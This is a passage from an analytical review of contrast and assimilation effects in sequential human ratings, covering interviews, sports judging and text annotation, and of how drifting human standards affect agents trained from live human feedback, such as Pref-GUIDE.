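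It did find that examiners scored the same videos 19.9 early in a session and 18.6 late in one. This supports the earlier concern about the Atari control group.

*Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments* (Radbruch and Schiprowski, 2021) used far more data, from about 29,000 interviews for a German student scholarship. The order of the candidates was largely random. Interviewers who had just voted for one candidate were about 6 percentage points less likely to vote for the next. The interviewers were former scholarship holders from various professions who took part every year or two, so they had practice but were not professional assessors.

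In this study, the previous candidate had about three times the influence of an average other candidate, so a simple running average may give the latest performance too little weight. The influence was stronger when two successive candidates resembled each other, for example in gender or field of study, and weaker after a break. It also faded as the interviewer met more candidates, as range-frequency theory predicts. When people rate agents, successive clips of one game look very much alike and usually follow without a break, but a person who rates hundreds of them also builds up many examples to compare with.

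In the UBC statement, Eva advised collecting enough evaluations of each person for the errors to average out. This works if the person sometimes follows strong performers and sometimes weak ones. But Yeates and colleagues point out that a borderline student could follow the same few strong students through every station of an examination. An agent that plays badly after a good spell is in a similar position, because everyone who has been watching it has seen the same good games.

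Training may even reverse the contrast effect. Zhao, Andersson and colleagues (2017), in *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings*, studied 88 qualified raters who marked English essays in a Chinese examination over five days. Their scores moved towards the ones they had just given (assimilation), though less so among the more experienced raters. Most earlier studies that found contrast in essay marking had used untrained people who marked only a few essays. Because the qualified raters showed assimilation, a correction designed for contrast would have made their scores worse.

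## Sports judges and text annotators: when an earlier score pulls the next one towards it

Gymnastics judges, like the Chinese essay markers, give many scores in a row. Damisch, Mussweiler and Plessner (2006), in *Olympic medals as fruits of comparison*, also found assimilation in scores from the 2004 Olympic Games. A gymnast who followed a high-scoring routine tended to receive a higher score.

Researchers in such studies usually measure the correlation between consecutive scores, which ranges from −1 to 1. A positive correlation suggests assimilation and a negative one suggests contrast. Zhao and colleagues report a correlation of 0.31 for gymnastics, after adjusting for the athletes' running order.

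Ramesh and colleagues mistakenly cite the gymnastics study as evidence of contrast. They describe it once as research on gymnastics and once, in a list of contrast effects, as research on synchronised swimming. The mistaken citation doesn't affect the data from their own trials, but it hides the study's finding that expert judges of live performances appeared to shift their scores towards the previous one, which is the opposite of contrast.

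### Sequences that nobody randomised

Unlike the Atari trials, sports competitions have no common target clip or random assignment. Every routine is different and somebody chooses the order, so neighbouring scores can be similar even if the judges ignore the previous routine.

In gymnastics the main danger is a running order that follows ability. If coaches send out their weaker athletes first, good routines will mostly follow other good routines. Damisch and colleagues controlled for running order, but this removes only the part of the resemblance that position explains. The formula for a partial correlation shows what can remain:

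partial correlation = (r_AB − r_AP × r_BP) / √((1 − r_AP²)(1 − r_BP²))

Here A is the previous score, B is the current score and P is the position in the order. Suppose teammates compete one after another and some teams are much stronger than others. Neighbouring scores might then correlate at 0.5, and each score might correlate with position at 0.5. The partial correlation would be (0.5 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.33, about the size of the Olympic result, even though no judge is biased.

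*Order Effects in Elite Gymnastics* (Joustra, Koning and Krumer, 2021) avoided the problem by using only finals in which organisers drew lots for the order. Its data cover 1,434 routines from 18 championships between 2009 and 2017. When the previous gymnast scored one standard deviation higher, the next gymnast's score changed by −0.013 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about ±0.055, which rules out an effect near 0.31. An earlier study of the 2009 world championships had also found no influence of the previous score.

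Gymnastics changed its scoring system after 2004, so the judges in Athens may really have behaved differently. But the better data give no reason to expect assimilation in gymnastics scores, and the Athens figure may largely reflect the order in which the gymnasts competed.

Differences in leniency between judges can create the same illusion when researchers pool their scores. Suppose one judge gives 7s and 8s at random and another gives 3s and 4s at random. Neither pays attention to the previous performance, yet the pooled correlation between neighbouring scores is 0.94, because 7s and 8s only follow 7s and 8s. Researchers can avoid this by analysing each judge separately or by including each judge's average in the model.

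### Contrast in Olympic diving

Divers' scores also depend on how hard their dives are. Kramer (2017), in *Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores*, analysed 3,872 scores from the finals of the 2012 and 2016 Games. In each final, eight pairs dived in five or six rounds. A computer drew the order for the first round at random, and later rounds used the same order. Eleven judges scored each dive from 0 to 10 without conferring.

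Kramer first correlated each judge's score with that judge's previous score across the whole event. The results were positive in all eight events and looked like assimilation. But the dives get harder in later rounds and the scores fall, so high scores sit next to each other early on and low scores sit next to each other later. When Kramer analysed each round separately, most of the correlations became negative:

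| Event | All rounds together | Within rounds | Within rounds, allowing for difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 women's 10 m | 0.28 | −0.33 | −0.37 |
| 2012 women's 3 m | 0.15 | −0.19 | −0.27 |
| 2012 men's 10 m | 0.09 | −0.32 | −0.24 |
| 2012 men's 3 m | 0.22 | −0.25 | −0.18 |
| 2016 women's 10 m | 0.27 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| 2016 women's 3 m | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| 2016 men's 10 m | 0.09 | −0.23 | −0.27 |
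| 2016 men's 3 m | 0.04 | −0.36 | −0.38 |

Kramer concludes that the judges showed contrast in six of the eight events. However, splitting the scores into short rounds creates a negative correlation by itself. If one dive in a round of eight is 7 points above the round's average, the other seven must together be 7 points below it, an average of 1 point each. A good dive is therefore usually followed by a slightly below-average one. Even unbiased judges would produce a correlation of about −1/7, or −0.14, and Kramer does not allow for this.

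The confidence intervals are also too narrow, because all eleven judges saw the same dives and each pair of divers followed the same rivals in every round. If a weak pair was drawn by chance to dive after a strong one, that one coincidence could be counted as many as 66 times. Treating each event as one observation is safer. The eight correlations within rounds then average −0.21, with a standard error of about 0.05, which is not far enough from −0.14 to rule out chance. The diving scores still suggest contrast, but the evidence is much weaker than it first appears.

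### Looking for similarities or differences

Damisch and colleagues were testing a theory by one of the three, the psychologist Thomas Mussweiler, in which a score can move towards the earlier one or away from it, depending on what the judge looks for. Unkelbach, Alves and colleagues (2023) describe the process in *Relativity in Social Cognition*. A judge first quickly checks whether the new performance resembles the standard, using a few obvious features such as whether both belong to the same category. The judge then looks for further similarities if the two seem alike, or further differences if they don't. Whatever the judge finds comes to mind most easily and shapes the score.

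A viewer who has just watched an expert play Pong will score the next agent higher if they look for similarities to the expert, because they notice its good returns, and lower if they look for differences, because they notice its misses.

Laboratory experiments support the theory better than the Olympic scores do, because the researchers could control what people looked for. Damisch and colleagues ran some experiments with students and others with experienced gymnastics judges. According to Kramer, they either gave people a preliminary task that encouraged them to look for similarities or differences, or made the two gymnasts appear to come from the same country or from different ones. Scores moved towards the previous score when the athletes seemed similar and away from it when they seemed different.

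Haar (2004), in *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Sequential Judgments*, found the same pattern when people graded two exam candidates, the first of whom did either well or badly. A preliminary task that focused people on similarities made assimilation more likely, and one that focused them on differences made contrast more likely. Across three experiments, assimilation was stronger than contrast. But a later meta-analysis of social comparison studies, which Unkelbach and colleagues discuss, found mostly contrast.

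One possible reason for the disagreement is that researchers used standards at different distances from the target. Unkelbach and colleagues describe experiments in which Barker and Imhoff showed people a neutral face beside a second face that looked more or less extraverted. In 81 small steps, the second face ranged from four standard deviations below average to four above. A moderately extraverted face made the neutral one seem more extraverted, and a very extraverted face made it seem less so. The theory predicts a curve of this kind:

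shift = a × d − b × d³

Here d is how far the standard lies above the target, and a and b are positive numbers. For small distances the first term is larger, so the judgement moves towards the standard. For large distances the second term exceeds the first, and the judgement moves away from the standard.

In the illustrative formula, rating = q + k(q − m), the distance d is m − q. The curve therefore makes the strength of contrast, k, depend on distance: k = b × d² − a. With a = 0.4 and b = 0.1, k is −0.3 when the reference level is one point from the performance, 0 at two points and 0.5 at three. Such a rater would need a different correction for every pair of clips.

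The point where assimilation turns into contrast also varied. In the first experiments, ratings of trustworthiness never showed contrast, even with the most extreme faces, and ratings of dominance never showed assimilation. Later experiments traced these differences to the wording of the questions. Whether a rater shows contrast could therefore depend on whether the question is "How good was this game?" or "How skilled is this player?", though no one seems to have tested this with learning agents.

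### What the theory predicts for learning agents

The theory, like Bless and Schwarz's account, predicts assimilation between two clips of one agent taken a few minutes apart in training. The clips show the same program on the same screen with nearly the same skill, so the rater should look for similarities. An agent that has just improved would then score too low, and one that has just got worse would score too high, whereas contrast would exaggerate both changes. With assimilation, the trainer's feedback would lag behind the agent's play, so new skills would get too little reward and lapses too little punishment.

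The theory predicts contrast for two visibly different agents, such as a beginner and an expert with different names or colours. A single agent could also cause contrast if it suddenly started playing much worse, because the clips before and after the change would look very different.

The Atari results fit these predictions only in part. The clips within each trial looked alike apart from the quality of play, and the ratings showed contrast. The theory can explain this when the gap in skill is large, as it was between the beginners and the moderate agents. It explains the Breakout results less well, because people rated the moderate agent almost as highly as the expert. Performances this similar should have produced assimilation, but scores fell after the expert clip, even if a general drop for second clips explains part of the fall. In the Pong trial with agents at 80 per cent of training,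 an expert clip should have raised the ratings of an almost equally good player, but there was no sign that it did.

The German scholarship interviews are another difficulty, because contrast there was stronger when successive candidates resembled each other. Unkelbach and colleagues note that people prefer to compare a target with something similar, so a shared gender or field of study could make the interviewer more likely to compare a candidate with the previous one. A difference in their performance could then still lead the interviewer to look for contrasts.

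Such explanations are plausible, but they make the theory easy to fit to any result. Kramer predicted assimilation in diving because synchronised divers try to look identical, which might lead judges to look for similarities. After finding contrast, Kramer suggested that judging synchronisation may lead them to look for differences instead. The same data could test this idea, because only five of the eleven judges scored synchronisation, while the other six each scored one diver's execution. If Kramer is right, contrast should be stronger among the five, but the published analysis combines all eleven judges.

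### Text annotators shift in both directions

People who label text for machine learning give long series of quick judgements, much like people who rate an agent's clips. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for sequence effects in four labelling tasks and found them in three. Their model predicts each answer from the previous one:

answer = β₀ + β₁ × (previous answer) + β₂ × (correct answer) + noise

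The correct answer came from experts or, for translations, from the average of at least 15 workers. Because the model includes it, two good items in a row do not by themselves count as a sequence effect. If workers judge each item on its own, β₁ is zero. A positive β₁ indicates assimilation, and a negative β₁ indicates contrast or something that looks like it. For the yes-or-no tasks, the researchers used the logistic version of this model and also controlled for how often each worker answered "true".

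In one of these tasks, workers decided whether one sentence followed from another, and in a second they decided which of two events happened first. After the researchers excluded workers who gave the same answer to every item, β₁ was −0.19 for the first task and −0.51 for the second. If a worker would otherwise have a 50 per cent chance of choosing a given answer, choosing it on the previous item lowers that chance to about 45 per cent in the first task and 38 per cent in the second.

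The gambler's fallacy could also explain these results. Mathur and colleagues suggest that workers may have expected the two answers to be about equally common and felt that a run of the same answer was due to end. This seems at least as likely as contrast, because neither answer is better than the other, so it is unclear what would raise or lower a worker's standard. A trainer who can only press "good" or "bad" could make the same error after a run of good moves.

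In the third task, workers rated the quality of machine translations on a 100-point slider, and their scores moved towards the score they had just given. The effect was very small among reliable workers (β₁ = 0.03) and much larger among those whose work the researchers had rejected (0.19). Among reliable workers, the effect fell from 0.044 in the first third of a batch of 100 sentences to 0.015 in the last third, perhaps because they were still learning to use the scale at the start.

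The true effect may be larger than 0.03. Everyone who rated a batch saw it in the same order, so any pull they shared also shifted the average used as the correct answer. Controlling for that average therefore hides part of the effect.

In the fourth task, workers rated emotion in news headlines, and there was no significant effect among the more accurate workers. Workers gave six other ratings before rating the same emotion again, which may have weakened the influence of the previous headline.

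Labels can also drift gradually without any pull from the previous item. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, studied 908 people who labelled 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, in batches of 50. Annotators were 2.8 percentage points less likely to label the fiftieth tweet in a batch as hate speech than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to label it as offensive language.

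Contrast could cause this decline if a stream of offensive tweets makes later ones seem mild. Annotators might also mark fewer problems as they get tired or bored, and Beck and colleagues lean towards this explanation. They cannot test either explanation, because all 15 people who labelled a batch saw it in the same order. The shared order also makes the evidence weaker than 44,550 independent labels would be. The data contain only 3,000 random placements of tweets, but the reported p-values treat every label as independent.

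### Averaging works only if the orders differ

These studies suggest several ways to reduce sequence effects without replacing absolute scores with comparisons. The most common is to average the scores of several raters. This reduces errors that differ from person to person, such as leniency or a moment's inattention, but not errors that all raters make on an item because they saw the same item just before it.

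Mathur and colleagues measured how much of the effect remains after averaging. In single ratings, translations that followed a good one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a bad one. With 15 ratings averaged per translation, the gap was still 0.12. Some of the gap may reflect real differences in quality, since each translation had only one predecessor, and averaging would not remove those differences. The researchers point out that if all raters see translations in the same order, someone could lower a rival translation system's scores by always placing its output after a bad translation.

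Their remedy is to give each worker a separate random order. This doesn't make any single score more accurate. Bruine de Bruin (2005), in *Save the last dance for me*, makes the same point about competitions, where a random draw gives everyone an equal chance of a good position but does not reduce the advantage of having it. With separate orders, however, one rater sees the item after a good one and another sees it after a bad one, so the shifts partly cancel. If each score shifts by a typical amount s, the error left in the average of n scores is

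same order for everyone: s
separate random orders: s / √n

With s = 0.5 and 16 raters, a shared order leaves an error of 0.5 and separate orders leave 0.125. Separate orders turn a bias into noise, which more ratings can reduce. This works for both contrast and assimilation, so researchers don't have to know which one their raters show. The benefit is smaller with few raters. In the Chinese examination, markers received essays at random, but most essays had only two markers, which would leave about 70 per cent of the original error.

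Randomizing the order of clips also leaves a shift common to all of them, because the rater's average reference level affects every score. Better clips still receive higher average ratings, but the constant shift can give an agent an incentive to quit or wander, as described earlier.

Live training makes it difficult to randomise the order of clips, because every trainer sees them in the order the agent learns. If the learning algorithm can wait for the scores, a designer could store clips from the whole of training and show them to each rater in a different order. But this would remove the feedback that MacGlashan and colleagues wanted to preserve, because the raters would no longer be responding to the learner's progress.

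Diving could adopt part of the remedy by drawing a new order for each round, as Kramer suggests. All the judges would still share each error, but the same pair would not follow the favourites every time. Divers would have unequal time to prepare between dives, a problem that doesn't arise with recorded clips.

### Showing the best and worst first

The remaining remedy is meant to prevent the shift by giving raters a stable scale before they start. *A theory-based intervention to prevent calibration effects in serial sport performance evaluations* (Fasold, Memmert and Unkelbach, 2015) tested it with 57 handball coaches. Each coach graded 20 videos of young players in a new random order. Some coaches graded a dribbling course and others a short gymnastics exercise. Before they began, about half the coaches in each group watched the two best and two worst performances from earlier tests.

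The researchers wanted to correct a habit of avoiding the top and bottom grades early in a series. A coach who gives the first good player the highest grade has nothing left for a better one, so it is safer to start near the middle. The table shows how often the coaches used the highest or lowest grade:

| Test | Videos | Saw the range first | Did not see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dribbling | First ten | 11 of 150 (7.3%) | 2 of 150 (1.3%) |
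| Dribbling | Last ten | 9 of 150 (6.0%) | 8 of 150 (5.3%) |
| Gymnastics | First ten | 15 of 130 (11.5%) | 5 of 130 (3.8%) |
| Gymnastics | Last ten | 14 of 130 (10.8%) | 9 of 130 (6.9%) |

Coaches who had seen the range used extreme grades about equally often throughout, while the others seldom used them at first. The difference between the groups was significant only in the first ten videos. In the gymnastics test, the early avoidance disappeared when the researchers also counted the second-highest and second-lowest grades as extreme. The researchers counted how often coaches gave extreme grades but didn't check whether the right players received them, so the experiment doesn't show that the grades became more accurate.

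It doesn't show that the remedy prevents contrast either, because Fasold and colleagues did not measure the influence of the previous video. Range-frequency theory gives some reason to expect that the remedy reduces contrast. In the earlier example, the same trainee received 2.4 after three good trainees and 4.6 after three poor ones. If the physician had first watched performances at 0 and 100, the range would have been the same in both cases, and the theory predicts ratings of 3.0 and 4.0. The gap shrinks from 2.2 points to 1.0, but some of it remains because the frequency principle still applies.

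Participants in the virtual dog experiment also saw the whole range before training began, but their feedback still depended on which dog they then trained. This is a reason not to expect more from showing people the range first. However, a stable scale would not prevent deliberate teaching, and it should not.

For learning agents, the designer also needs examples of the worst and best performance. An agent at the start of training can supply the worst, but the best may not exist yet. Fasold and colleagues took their examples from earlier tests, and a designer could similarly use a human expert or an agent from a previous project. If the new agent later surpasses that example, it extends the range again. Unlike random ordering, a fixed range could reduce the bias in each individual score, so it would be useful in live training, where the order cannot change. For stored clips, a designer could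 use both methods, so that the examples limit each shift and separate random orders average out the rest.

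## Fifty people guiding agents live: turning scores into short-range comparisons

When people train an agent live, researchers cannot shuffle the order of what they see. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) instead changes how the computer uses the scores. It compares two moments a few seconds apart and keeps only which one the person scored higher. A standard that rises slowly over ten minutes barely changes in five seconds, so it should affect both scores about equally.

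### The recorded scores

Ji and Chen took all their feedback from *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), in which 50 adults with no training in the tasks scored agents that were learning three games. In Bowling, the agent chooses where to release the ball and how to steer it. In Find Treasure, it searches a maze and can see only the parts it has explored. In Hide and Seek, it chases a simple computer-controlled opponent through a maze. In both maze games, the agent earns 10 points for reaching the target and loses 1 for every step.

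People scored the agent by moving a mouse pointer over a window, and the pointer's position set a value between −1 and 1. The program added this value to the game's own reward and trained the agent with DDPG, an actor-critic method. To allow for reaction time, it matched each score with what the agent was doing two seconds earlier in Bowling, or one second earlier in the maze games.

Meanwhile, a neural network learned to predict the person's scores from the agent's situation and action. Later the network took the person's place, and training continued. Zhang and colleagues report success rates in the maze games up to 30 per cent higher than DDPG achieved without human help. But they assumed, as TAMER does, that a person's score is a fixed function of the agent's situation and action, so the network's predictions would become less accurate if the person's standard changed.

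Ji and Chen replaced this network and kept everything else. They restarted the agents from copies saved when people stopped scoring, after 5 minutes of Bowling or 10 minutes of a maze game. Both methods therefore began with the same agents and scores, so a difference in later performance should come from the learned reward.

### From scores to comparisons

Each scored moment is a short clip of three images with the agent's actions. A window of 10 consecutive moments covers 5 seconds, so ten minutes of feedback contain about 1,200 moments. The program compares all 45 pairs within a window, then moves the window forward by one moment and repeats.

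Each pair, A and B, gets a label y. The label is 0.5 if the scores differ by less than 5 per cent of the feedback range, which is 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. Otherwise, it is 1 if A has the higher score and 0 if B does. The threshold prevents a slight hand tremor from counting as a preference.

The labels train a reward model r through the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

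This is the formula from the start of the report in another form. Training adjusts r to make the following loss as small as possible across all the pairs:

loss = −[y × log P + (1 − y) × log(1 − P)]

Suppose the model gives A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, so that P is 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the person scored A higher and 1.31 if they scored B higher. For a tie it is 0.81, and equal rewards would reduce it to 0.69, so training on ties moves the two rewards closer together. The size of a difference in scores has no effect once it exceeds the threshold, so gaps of 0.11 and 1.5 both produce the label 1.

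Because the windows overlap, 1,200 scores yield 53,595 labels from only 10,755 different pairs of moments. Neighbouring moments usually appear together in nine windows, while moments 4.5 seconds apart appear together in one, so the two moments in a label are 1.8 seconds apart on average. All the labels come from the same 1,200 scores by one person, so having more labels than scores does not mean having more evidence.

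Ji and Chen call this version Pref-GUIDE Individual because it builds a separate reward model for each person. In Pref-GUIDE Voting, all 50 models compare each pair of moments, including pairs from other people's sessions. If 30 models score A higher, 10 score B higher and 10 score them about equally, the label becomes (30 + 5)/50 = 0.7. A final reward model learns from these averaged labels.

Emotion researchers had already converted continuous ratings in a similar way. *The Arousal video Game AnnotatIoN (AGAIN) Dataset* (2021) collected continuous ratings of how arousing video games are and turned them into pairwise comparisons within each person's session. *Emotions as Ambiguity-aware Ordinal Representations* (2025) gives the usual reason, that people struggle to place their feelings consistently on a fixed scale. Pref-GUIDE makes its comparisons within five seconds instead of across a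 whole session.

### Why a slow change cancels out

The illustrative formula, rating = q + k(q − m), shows what the short window achieves. If A and B have reference levels m_A and m_B, then

rating(A) − rating(B) = (1 + k)(q_A − q_B) − k(m_A − m_B)

When the reference level is the same for both behaviours, the last term is zero. The better behaviour then gets the higher score for any positive k, however harsh or generous the person has become.

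Regression on the raw scores has no such protection. Take k = 0.5 and a person whose reference level rises from 0.2 early in training to 0.8 late in training:

| Behaviour | Quality | Early score | Late score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the maze | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Approaching the treasure | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

An improving agent mostly searches at first and mostly approaches the treasure later. If 90 per cent of the searching is early and 90 per cent of the approaching is late, searching gets an average score of 0.47 and approaching gets 0.53. Regression would assign the two behaviours almost the same value, although at any given time the person scored an approach 0.3 higher than a search.

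The reference level can move a little between the two scores. With k = 0.5, A still beats B if its advantage in quality is more than a third of the difference between their reference levels. A steady rise from 0.2 to 0.8 over ten minutes moves the reference level by only 0.0045 in 4.5 seconds. This could reverse a comparison only if the two behaviours differed in quality by less than 0.0015, and the program would record such a pair as a tie.

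However, the comparisons also discard the zero point. The formula uses only differences, so the labels don't show whether the reward for an average step should be positive, negative or zero. This matters in the maze games because an attempt ends when the agent reaches its target. If the learned reward is 1 point too high at every step and the program adds it to the game's reward, the extra point cancels the penalty for taking time. The published algorithm has no step that sets the zero point. Regression on raw scores learns a zero point from the person's scores, though contrast may have shifted it.

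### Results

After people finished guiding them, the agents trained for another 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in each maze game. Ji and Chen averaged each result over five runs with different random numbers. Following Zhang and colleagues, they reported results both for all 50 people and for the 15 who had done best on six cognitive tests of skills such as reaction speed and mental rotation.

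They present the scores and success rates as curves without printing the values, so the table gives only the direction of each result:

| Comparison | Bowling | Find Treasure | Hide and Seek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual against regression, top 15 people | Better | Better | Better |
| Voting against regression, all 50 people | Better | Better | Better |
| Voting against expert-written rewards | No expert reward | Better | Better |
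| Voting against one model trained on everyone's pairs | Worse | Better | Better |

The first row is the fairest test of short-range comparisons, because both methods used the same person's scores. Ji and Chen call the improvement significant but report no statistical test. The advantage also depends on who gave the scores. Across all 50 people, the Individual version did slightly worse than regression in Find Treasure, so converting scores into comparisons does not reliably make up for poor feedback.

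Voting did better than regression with either group, but each regression model learned from one person's scores, whereas the voting model learned from 50 people's. Comparing voting with the single model trained on all the pairs is fairer, and that comparison gave mixed results. Labels that recorded the degree of agreement worked better than a simple majority vote, which would treat a narrow 26–24 split as a certain preference.

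The expert-written reward function gave the agent credit for exploring until the target came into view, and then for getting closer to it. The voting agents did better than this reward function in both maze games, although Zhang and colleagues had treated it as an upper limit on what human guidance could achieve. This shows that feedback from 50 people can outperform one particular hand-written rule, but a better rule might have been harder to beat.

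Ji and Chen also found that Voting performed about equally well for the top 15 people and for all 50. They think this is because voting filters out the noise from weaker evaluators. But if all 50 models voted in both cases, as their description of the method implies, similar results would be less surprising, because the two groups of agents learned from the same kind of consensus and differed mainly in where they started.

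The votes give little evidence that the top 15 judged better. They make up 30 per cent of the evaluators and cast between 29.9 and 31.0 per cent of the winning votes, depending on the game. Their models were therefore at most about 3 per cent more likely than average to match the consensus.

### What happens without the window

Ji and Chen removed parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered, using the top 15 people's feedback. Performance dropped noticeably when they removed the tie rule or drew pairs from the whole session instead of from short windows.

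The drop without windows is the best evidence in the paper that people's standards changed. If scores varied only through random slips of attention, a pair ten minutes apart would be as reliable as a pair two seconds apart, and might be more useful, since the agent's behaviour would usually have changed more. A slow change in the standard explains why nearby pairs worked better.

Some doubt remains because removing the window changes the set of pairs as well as the time between them. A session of 1,200 moments contains 719,400 possible pairs, and Ji and Chen do not state how many they used. They also did not test regression on scores after subtracting the average of the surrounding five seconds, which would cancel a slow change too while preserving the size of each difference. Without this test, the improvement over raw regression could come from using nearby scores, from using comparisons,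 or from both.

Comparing each score with nearby ones does not always help. In *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) used scores from 0 to 10 to train a robot arm to press a button. In one condition, a program labelled each score good if it exceeded the average of a sliding window of 20 scores, and bad otherwise. Robots trained on these labels performed worst, earning about one point less than robots trained on raw scores. The best method sorted each person's scores into a high and a low group and weighted them accordingly. Robots trained this way earned about six points more than those trained with the sliding window.

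A likely reason is that even in a run of good moves, roughly half fall below the local average. The program labels those moves "bad", and the learning algorithm uses the label as an absolute rating of the move. Pref-GUIDE only ranks the same move below a better one nearby.

### Similar behaviour, different scores

Ji and Chen offer more direct evidence that standards change. They used an image-recognition network to turn each short clip into a list of numbers, then placed similar clips close together on a flat map and coloured each point by its score. If a person always gave the same behaviour the same score, neighbouring points should have similar colours, but for most of the 50 people the colours were mixed. They also show pairs of similar-looking clips from different times in one session that received very different scores.

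Their explanation is that people first reward an agent for trying and later expect it to reach the goal. This is plausible, and it resembles the deliberate teaching that COACH was built to use. But the maps are coloured by score and don't show time, so we can't tell from them whether the scores drifted. Clips that an image-recognition network treats as similar may also differ in ways that matter to a person, such as whether the agent is turning towards the treasure or away from it.

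Yu and colleagues' study includes the control that the maps lack. They asked 90 online workers to judge 200 three-second clips of the robot arm. Half the workers (45) scored each clip from 0 to 10, and the other half rated it "good" or "bad". The second 100 clips were exact copies of the first 100 in the same order, but nobody told the workers this. Those who gave scores repeated their earlier score only 25.2 per cent of the time, and came within two points of it 77.7 per cent of the time. For 27 of these 45 workers, the scores differed significantly between the two identical halves.

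Contrast with the previous clip cannot explain this, because every clip except the first followed the same clip both times. A response to the robot's progress cannot explain it either, because the robot made no progress. Scores for similar behaviour can therefore differ widely without either cause. Among workers whose average score changed, more became generous than harsh (48 against 26, counting both groups). A standard that rises with experience should instead make people harsher.

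Fatigue is another possibility. According to the participant instructions in *CREW* (2024), which describes the software that ran the three games, people guide agents for about 30 minutes in total. Someone who loses interest and stops moving the pointer keeps giving the same score. Pref-GUIDE turns five seconds of this into 45 ties, so the reward model learns that everything in that window was equally good.

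Reaction time could also scatter the scores, and short windows make the method more sensitive to it. Zhang and colleagues chose their delays of one and two seconds after trying the task themselves. *Jointly Aligning and Predicting Continuous Emotion Annotations* (2019) reports that the best corrections for one dataset of emotion ratings were two seconds for one scale and four for another. Suppose an agent alternates between moving away from the treasure for one second and towards it for one second. If the correction is off by one second, every score for approaching is assigned to a retreat, and the comparisons reverse. Regression suffers from this error too, but it can also learn from differences between longer stretches of play, which a one-second error hardly affects.

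A single fixed delay may still be good enough if it is matched to the person. *Impact of annotation modality on label quality and model performance* (2022) cites earlier work in which a constant correction usually did as well as a more complicated one. Its own experiment on labelling laughter in videos measured each annotator's delay using test clips with known timing. A session for training agents could begin with the same kind of test.

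Existing recordings could help separate these explanations. If scores for the same behaviour differ only through random noise, the gap between them should not depend on how much time has passed. If the standard also wanders at random, the average squared gap should grow with the time t between the two moments:

average squared gap = 2σ² + v × t

Here σ² is the variance of the noise and v measures how fast the standard changes. A positive v would show that standards change, though the cause could be fatigue rather than contrast. To detect contrast, researchers would need to match similar moments and check whether those that followed better play received lower scores. The public *Pref-GUIDE Dataset* (Ji, 2025) contains 31.2 gigabytes of saved training data and should make some of these tests possible.

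### When the standard moves within the window

The cancellation argument holds only if the reference level stays almost constant for five seconds. The experiments with physicians and interviewers suggest that the latest performance can shift a rater's standard immediately. If each moment becomes the reference for the next, short-range comparisons can rank the worse behavior higher.

Suppose three consecutive moments have qualities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, and k = 0.5. The second and third scores are

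0.5 + 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.9) = 0.30

0.4 + 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.5) = 0.35

The third moment is worse than the second but scores higher, because it follows a mediocre moment instead of an excellent one. With k = 0.5, this happens whenever the first drop in quality is more than three times as large as the second.

The scores differ by only 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the tie rule would limit the error here. But if the third moment has a quality of 0.45, its score is 0.425. The gap is then 0.125, and the program records a clear preference for the worse moment. Narrowing the window would not help, because the error occurs between neighbouring moments, and the overlapping windows already count those pairs most often.

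Assimilation can cause the opposite mistake. A person may move the pointer only part of the way to where it should be before the next score is recorded. Suppose the pointer starts at 0.9 and covers half the distance each time, and the next two moments have qualities of 0.3 and 0.35. They get scores of 0.6 and 0.475, so the second moment scores 0.125 lower despite being slightly better, because the pointer is still moving down.

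Many of these errors should cancel out over a whole session, because the same behaviour follows different things at different times. Voting should help further, because each person trained a separate agent and so saw a different sequence of moments, much as annotators do when each is given items in a separate random order.

Neither remedy works if a behaviour nearly always follows the same event. In Find Treasure, the first steps of a new attempt often come right after the agent reaches the treasure, so they will look dull by comparison to everyone. The published algorithm lets a window span two attempts, so it compares those first steps directly with the success before them. A designer could at least end each window when an attempt ends.

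Another approach is to estimate the influence of earlier moments and subtract it. Mozer, Pashler and colleagues (2010), in *Improving Human Judgments by Decontaminating Sequential Dependencies*, start from the view that people cannot use an absolute scale and instead rely on reference points from recent experience. In the illustrative formula, if the reference is always the previous moment, its quality can be used to recover the next:

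q(now) = [rating(now) + k × q(previous)] / (1 + k)

For the second moment above, this correctly gives (0.30 + 0.5 × 0.9)/1.5 = 0.5, and for the third, (0.35 + 0.5 × 0.5)/1.5 = 0.4. The calculation also works with a poor starting guess, because with k = 0.5 each step cuts the error to a third. But it requires the right k, including the right sign.

If training can pause, a designer can instead try to help people keep a steady standard as they score. *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023) describes a screen that shows four earlier clips with the scores the person gave them. The reward model rates two of these about the same as the new clip, and the other two show the most similar movements. People can revise the old scores or skip a clip they find difficult. A simulated robot learned to press a button from about 300 scores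 collected with this screen, but the test involved only a handful of users and did not measure contrast effects. Someone who has to score a moving agent every half second would have no time to consult the examples.

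## Scoring one clip or choosing between two

Pref-GUIDE builds its comparisons from scores that people gave to single moments. A designer can instead show people two clips together and ask which is better. This should give the same protection against a slowly drifting standard.

### The first clip comparisons

Researchers had trained agents on people's choices before, but in simpler tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to deep neural networks that played Atari games and controlled simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the better clip in each pair. They could also call the clips equal or say they couldn't compare them, in which case the program discarded the pair. Each answer took three to five seconds on average.

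A reward model learned from the choices using the Bradley-Terry formula, and the agent trained on the model's predictions while people kept choosing between new pairs. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with about 700 choices per task performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Results on Atari games, with 5,500 choices per game, were more mixed.

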